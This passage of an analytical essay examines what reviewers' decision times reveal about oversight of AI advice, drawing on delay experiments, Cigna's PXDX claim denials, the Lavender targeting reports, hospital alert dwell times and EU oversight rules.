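This explains why the forcing designs in the meal experiment hardly changed people's total scores. Correct choices of the carbohydrate source rose by 19 points when the AI was wrong. That happened on a quarter of questions, so it should have added almost 5 points to the overall score, but the score rose by only 1. Working backward, people must have chosen correctly on about 72% of the questions with right advice when they saw it immediately and about 67% with the forcing designs. That cost nearly 4 points. (These are rough figures, because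 the published averages come from separate statistical models. The calculation also uses correct answers instead of rejections, since someone who rejects wrong advice can still choose the wrong ingredient from a list of ten.)

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad and time as free. To include their costs, let L₁ be the loss from accepting wrong advice, L₂ the loss from rejecting right advice, and c the cost of the wait. The delay is worth having if

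(1 − q) × fall in W × L₁ − q × fall in R × L₂ > c

Say an aid is right 90% of the time, and a ten-second delay lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 20 points and acceptance of right advice by 1 point. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice each cost £50, the delay saves £1.00 and loses 45p per case on average, for a net gain of 55p. Ten seconds of a reviewer's time at £30 an hour costs about 8p, so the delay is worthwhile. If each mistake costs £5, the net gain is 5.5p and the delay isn't worth the reviewer's time.

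A delay that reduces accuracy can still be worthwhile if one kind of mistake costs more than the other. If acceptance of right advice falls by 3 points instead of 1, and both mistakes cost £50, the delay loses 35p per case before counting anyone's time. But if rejecting right advice costs only £5, perhaps because the case then goes to a colleague who usually corrects the mistake, the same delay gains about 86p per case, even though it produces more wrong decisions. A hospital worried about a rare but dangerous error might reasonably accept more mistakes overall, as long as someone has also measured how the delay affects acceptance of right advice.

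Most organisations won't know these numbers in advance, but they could estimate them by delaying a random selection of cases and finding out later which advice was right. Counting only the wrong recommendations that people rejected would make almost any delay look useful.

### Giving more time to uncertain cases

The break-even table suggests putting delays where the aid is least reliable. Rastogi and colleagues turn this idea into a policy for dividing a fixed amount of time between cases. The policy is meant for settings such as fraud monitoring, where software may flag more invoices than a team of experts can examine at length.

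The policy uses the AI's confidence, its own estimate of the chance that it is right. The researchers assume that more time improves decisions when confidence is low, and either makes no difference or makes decisions worse when confidence is high. People should therefore spend the minimum time on confident predictions and all the remaining time on the others. If a team has 1,750 seconds for 100 cases, half of them uncertain, and the minimum is 10 seconds per case, the confident cases take 500 seconds in total, which leaves 25 seconds for each uncertain one.

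The policy depends on the AI being more confident when it is more likely to be right. If the AI is confident but wrong, the policy would direct people's attention away from the cases that most need it, so the researchers recommend giving people some time even on confident predictions.

They tested the policy with 479 people and the same kind of student records. This time they trained the AI on only seven of the ten facts, while people saw all ten. Each person judged 40 students, and the AI was unsure about half of them. On its own, it was right 60% of the time.

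| Group | Time per case | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 s | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Equal time | 17.5 s | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 s | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Time by confidence | 25 s if unsure, 10 s if confident | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Time by confidence, with confidence shown | 25 s if unsure, 10 s if confident | 61.9% | 43.8% |

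Overall accuracy was about the same in every group. The policy helped people correct the AI's low-confidence errors only when they also saw whether its confidence was low or high. Even then, they did much worse on those cases than people without an AI.

The middle rows of the table are the most informative about time. When the AI was unsure and wrong, people with 25 seconds were right 37.5% of the time, and people with 17.5 seconds were right 36.4% of the time. People who had 25 seconds and also saw the confidence level were right 43.8% of the time. Knowing which advice to doubt seems to have helped more than having extra time. The experiment can't settle this, because no group saw the confidence level without the uneven times, and people may need the extra seconds to act on a warning.

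This is disappointing after the 19-point increase in the first experiment. One likely reason is that the second experiment contained no planted errors. People had to catch the model's real mistakes, and as in the first experiment, more time didn't help much with those. Comparing 17.5 seconds with 25 is also a weaker test than comparing 10 with 25.

The uneven times may have had a side effect. Without the confidence label, people on the policy agreed with confident predictions 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the equal-time and random-time groups. The researchers suggest that these people came to distrust the AI because they spent their longest periods with its worst advice. If so, a delay can affect later decisions as well as the one it interrupts.

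### Time people are given and time they take

Extra time can help some people reject some wrong advice. But as with time pressure, we can't infer from this what a quick decision means when people choose how long to take. This is because setting the time at random removes the usual connection between speed and how clear the case is.

The two can differ greatly. Suppose, for example, people naturally take 10 seconds on clear cases and 25 on unclear ones, and that another 15 seconds would help equally with both.

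| | Natural time | Wrong advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected after 15 more seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 10 s | 80% | 90% |
| Unclear cases | 25 s | 40% | 50% |

Here, making people wait always reduces overreliance. But when people choose their own pace, they reject wrong advice twice as often in fast decisions as in slow ones. A manager who treated short decision times as a sign of overreliance would therefore flag the better decisions.

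Conversely, if careless people are fast and careful ones slow, natural speed could be a good sign of overreliance even if a forced wait had no effect, because the careless people wouldn't use the extra time to consider the advice. An effect of added time is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for natural speed to be informative. Some things also slow people down without making them more critical, as higher stakes did in Johnson's experiment.

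A forced delay also makes the recorded time less useful. Everyone in a 25-second slot spends 25 seconds on the case, even someone who decided after three. Rastogi and colleagues therefore recorded when people clicked on an answer, but they note that people may have kept thinking afterwards. When the advice comes late, the time measured from its appearance leaves out any thinking the person did during the wait.

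An experiment could connect the two kinds of time by first recording how quickly people accept advice at their own pace, then delaying a random half of their later cases. If the people who had been fastest on comparable cases rejected much more wrong advice after a delay, and the slower people didn't, natural speed would be a useful guide to who needs more time. If the delay didn't change the fast people's answers, they might have been checking all along or might have sat through the delay without checking. Including some wrong advice that a brief check would expose could help show which.

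Existing studies come close to this design but don't sort people by their earlier decision times. Swaroop and colleagues found that a slower procedure helped people who had accepted wrong advice most often earlier in the session, and *Adjust for Trust* delayed people who said they trusted the AI. We can't tell from either result whether earlier decision times would have identified the same people.

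## Seconds per decision as evidence about deployed systems

Researchers who run experiments usually know which advice was wrong, but someone investigating a real organisation often has only a log, or a witness's memory, of how long people took to decide. Two well-known investigations, one into an American health insurer and one into the Israeli army, used decision times as evidence that people were approving whatever a machine proposed. Hospitals also record how long doctors take to close on-screen warnings.

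### An insurer's 1.2 seconds

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system at the insurer Cigna. Software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which Cigna would cover the test or procedure. If it wasn't, the claim went to one of Cigna's doctors, who signed the denial. Internal documents showed that doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

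The average was 1.2 seconds per claim, but doctors may have spent much less on most claims and much longer on a few. Former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches, and one said that 50 took ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. If doctors spent 0.2 seconds on each of 995 claims and 200 seconds on each of another five, the average would still be about 1.2 seconds.

But a very low average limits how many claims anyone can have studied. Because times can't be negative,

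share of cases that took at least t seconds ≤ average time ÷ t

If it takes at least 30 seconds to open and read a patient's file, an average of 1.2 seconds per claim means that doctors can have read at most 1.2 ÷ 30, or 4%, of the files. They must have denied at least 288,000 of the 300,000 claims without reading the file. This bound follows from Markov's inequality and holds however the times are distributed. It is much weaker for longer averages. An average of 20 seconds would allow two-thirds of the cases to have taken 30 seconds or more.

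The number of claims gives a rough check that doesn't depend on Cigna's timing. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Forty working days of eight hours contain 1,152,000 seconds, so a doctor who did nothing else could have spent only 9.5 seconds on each claim on average.

The strongest evidence, though, is about what the doctors had to do. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. The doctors never had to open a file, and two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked basic information such as the patient's gender. A doctor could have spent ten minutes on such a claim without reviewing the patient's medical record.

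Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right codes. It also said it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that these reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. Cigna declined to elaborate and didn't explain how a doctor could examine a claim in so little time.

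Two Cigna members later sued the company, citing the 1.2-second figure. The Hospitalist's report on the case calls it the average time for processing claims with the system, but ProPublica's figure covers only claims that doctors denied, not those the software approved. Cigna told CBS News that the lawsuit was "highly questionable".

None of this shows how many denials were wrong. ProPublica describes a patient whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna twice refused to pay for it, until an outside reviewer found that the test had been necessary. One reversal is little evidence about the other denials, and counting reversals wouldn't help much, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. But many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, even if the denial is correct.

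Skipping that review made financial sense for Cigna. Former executives said processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests.

### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. One source said, in a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), that officers normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The army didn't require them to check thoroughly why the system had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence.

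The 20-second figure comes from memory, not from a log, and the original wording attributes it to a single source. The Guardian's report, which appears in Magzter's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, quotes one unnamed officer, possibly the same person, who spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. A later essay, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, attributes the 20 seconds to "intelligence officers" in general. Several officers may well have worked this way. A remembered typical time also doesn't show whether a few targets took much longer.

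The officer seems to have considered targets one at a time, unlike the Cigna doctors, who worked in batches. Twenty seconds is also probably enough to check whether someone is male. In this case, what the officer checked is more damning than how long it took, because the check could catch very few mistakes. An officer who spent five minutes on it still wouldn't discover that the machine had misidentified a male civilian as a militant.

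The Israel Defense Forces dispute the description. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denies using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists and calls the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, but it doesn't mention the 20 seconds. In a longer statement, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians. It also says that an entry in Lavender can't be the only basis for identifying someone as a target.

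If officers followed these rules, 20 seconds at one stage would greatly understate the time people spent on each target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) asks what happens after the machine's initial assessment, and whether anyone vets the targets before they reach the team that handles the strike. But the IDF is describing what officers are supposed to do, which may differ from what the sources say they did. Extra stages also help only if somebody looks at the evidence again. If three officers each take 20 seconds to confirm that the previous stage is complete, they spend a minute in total without reading the intelligence. A record of which files each officer opened would be better evidence than the time they spent.

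### How long warnings stay open

In hospitals, an electronic health record may interrupt a doctor with a pop-up alert, such as a warning that a patient is allergic to a drug. McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015), in *Alert dwell time*, introduced a measure of how long such alerts stay open:

dwell time = time the alert closes − time it appears

An alert that appears at 10:14:03.2 and closes at 10:14:05.6 has a dwell time of 2.4 seconds. McDaniel and colleagues found a median dwell time of 8 seconds in a children's hospital.

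*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1.2 million alerts from hospitals and clinics at Duke University. It excluded any that stayed open for more than ten minutes. The median time open was 2.4 seconds for patients in hospital and 3.6 seconds for outpatients. Alerts about patient safety stayed open for just over 5 seconds in both settings.

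Doctors can reject advice quickly as well as accept it, and dwell time includes both. A Cigna doctor who clicked quickly was following the software's recommendation, but a doctor who quickly closes an allergy warning and prescribes the drug anyway is rejecting the software's advice. If the warning was right and she hasn't read it, that is underreliance. A hospital that pools all its dwell times can't tell from the average whether its doctors are relying on the software too much or too little.

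Elias and colleagues suspect that many alerts closed in under two seconds reflect habit, but they can't rule out that doctors recognise an alert and decide in that time. Wang, Goh and colleagues make a stronger case for habit in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (2022). At a hospital campus in Singapore, they followed one new alert that asked doctors to consider whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. Doctors dismissed 91% of 66,049 alerts, and dismissed 72.5% in under three seconds. The average response took 5.9 seconds the first time a doctor saw the alert and 2.4 seconds the sixtieth time.

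The researchers gave each doctor a habit strength, H, which started at zero and changed after every alert:

new H = old H + α × (action − old H)

The action is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast habits form. With α at 0.1, H rises to 0.1 after one dismissal, 0.19 after two and 0.65 after ten. A one-standard-deviation increase in H was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert, depending on α.

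But H is only a weighted record of past dismissals. A doctor who dismissed the alert ten times, each time after carefully deciding that a patient needed the catheter, would also reach 0.65. The analysis adjusts for stable differences between doctors and for things like the patient's age and length of stay, but not for whether the catheter was necessary. So some doctors may have kept dismissing the alert because it was irrelevant each time.

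The alert also came back whenever a doctor who had dismissed it reopened the patient's record. On average, a doctor saw it about eight times for the same patient. Nobody could read the alert's 18-word main sentence in under a second, but a doctor who had read it that morning didn't need to read it again.

One way to allow for repetition is to add up the time across a whole visit, as *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* does for alerts about smoking. If a doctor postpones the same alert three times and spends three seconds on it each time, the total is nine seconds. The study also separates time spent completing an alert from time spent postponing it.

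Doctors can be right to dismiss most alerts. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors initially accepted only 11.8% of warnings about very severe drug interactions, yet most of the overrides were justified. For example, the software warned about two blood thinners prescribed within 14 days of each other even when the patient never took both at once. The finding that most overrides were justified rests partly on how rarely pharmacists recommended anything, which is imperfect evidence because the pharmacists were overriding many of the same alerts.

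### Faster without being worse

In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues tested whether shorter dwell times go with worse decisions. They had 127 university students order 60 medicines on a real prescribing system, with alerts on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders. Everyone then ordered another 20 medicines and saw the same ten alerts, half of which pointed to a real error.

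| Alerts in the first part | Median dwell time in the second part | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of orders | 15.6 s | 86.7% |
| 50% of orders | 10.8 s | 91.1% |
| 80% of orders | 10.2 s | 86.2% |

Students who had seen the most alerts were about a third faster than those who had seen the fewest, but no less accurate. Dwell time also didn't predict whether a response was correct. The researchers suggest that frequent alerts taught students not to bother reading them, but these results could also mean that students learned to read them faster.

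The students' odds of responding correctly were 4.5 times as high when they should have overridden the alert as when they should have canceled the order. This suggests that they tended to override alerts too readily, which would be dangerous in a hospital. A hospital could detect this tendency by checking a sample of decisions, but not by timing them.

Reviews of alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts because there are too many, haven't settled on a better measure. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined how to measure it. The reviews mostly reported the number of alerts and how often doctors overrode or accepted them. Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses. By that standard, Baysari's faster students showed no fatigue.

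Some logs record what a doctor did as well as how long it took. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 alerts that doctors could open when they chose. Doctors went straight to the patient's record after 55% of the alerts that recommended a medication, but after only 28% of those that just gave information. This makes sense, because a doctor is more likely to need the record before changing a prescription. When doctors didn't open the record, they still kept the alert on the screen for a median of 15 seconds, which a rule based on time alone might have counted as a careful check.

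### When one answer takes more work

The time also depends on how much work each answer takes to enter. Elias and colleagues report median times for each action that closed an alert.

| Action | Patients in hospital | Outpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the alert | 2.2 s | 3.5 s |
| Cancel or exit | 2.5 s | 3.1 s |
| Change an order | 3.1 s | 3.4 s |
| Type a response or pick one from a menu | 7.1 s | 6.0 s |

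Accepting and cancelling took about the same time when each needed one click, while typing or choosing a response took roughly two to three times as long. Some of the extra time may have been spent thinking, especially since safety alerts more often required such a response, but some of it was spent typing.

Suppose a reviewer considers every recommendation for four seconds. Accepting takes one more second for a click, and rejecting takes 16 more to write a reason. The log will record five seconds for each acceptance and 20 for each rejection, and her manager might conclude that she accepts without thinking and deliberates at length before rejecting. In an accumulation model, the typing counts as non-decision time. An analyst who assumes the same non-decision time for both answers could mistake the typing for a higher threshold for rejecting.

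The catheter alert had the opposite bias. Doctors could dismiss it with one click, but had to give a reason or order the catheter's removal to make it go away for good. They may have dismissed it quickly partly because that was the easiest way to get back to work.

Unequal effort can change decisions as well as their times. If our reviewer doubts 20 recommendations but has to write a reason for each rejection, she might reject only the ten she is surest are wrong and accept the other ten. She may have hesitated over those ten, so the acceptances that most deserve a second look could be slower than the rest. Logging when she first clicks "accept" or "reject", before she writes anything, would remove most of the typing time but not her reluctance to reject. Asking her to give reasons for a random sample of acceptances too would help reduce that reluctance.

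Approval times are also hard to interpret when AI agents that write code or operate a computer ask permission to act. Approving a command may take one keystroke, while rejecting it usually means explaining what to do instead. A developer might approve an edit in a second because she plans to read all the changes at the end and can undo them. A one-second approval would be more worrying for a command that deletes a customer database. If she tells the agent to stop asking about some kinds of command, those commands have no approval time, and the average over the remaining prompts could rise even though she is checking less.

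### What regulators ask for

American officials who commented on PXDX were mainly concerned about whether a doctor had reviewed the claim. California requires a "thorough, fair and objective investigation", and Dave Jones, its former insurance commissioner, told ProPublica it was hard to imagine that a review lasting only seconds would meet that standard. The Maryland Insurance Administration said that medical directors would struggle to comply with state law if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output without further review. Neither Jones nor the Maryland regulator said how many seconds would be enough.

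European data-protection law takes a similar approach. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Under guidelines that EU data-protection authorities finalized in 2018, token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from that rule. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has advised that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

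Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. For remote biometric identification, with some exceptions, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. Neither Article 14 nor the data-protection guidance sets a minimum review time.

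A reviewer could meet a minimum review time by leaving each case open until the time was up, and an organisation might accept this. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations, whereas clinicians wanted it to improve care.

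Regulators could make better use of decision times to check whether an organisation's claims are plausible. If a company says that its reviewers read every file, a regulator can ask how many cases each reviewer closed last month, how many of those were closed in batches, and how long the files are. Suppose one reviewer closed 6,000 cases in 160 working hours. That leaves an average of at most 96 seconds per case, so if each file takes ten minutes to read, she can have read no more than 16% of them in full.
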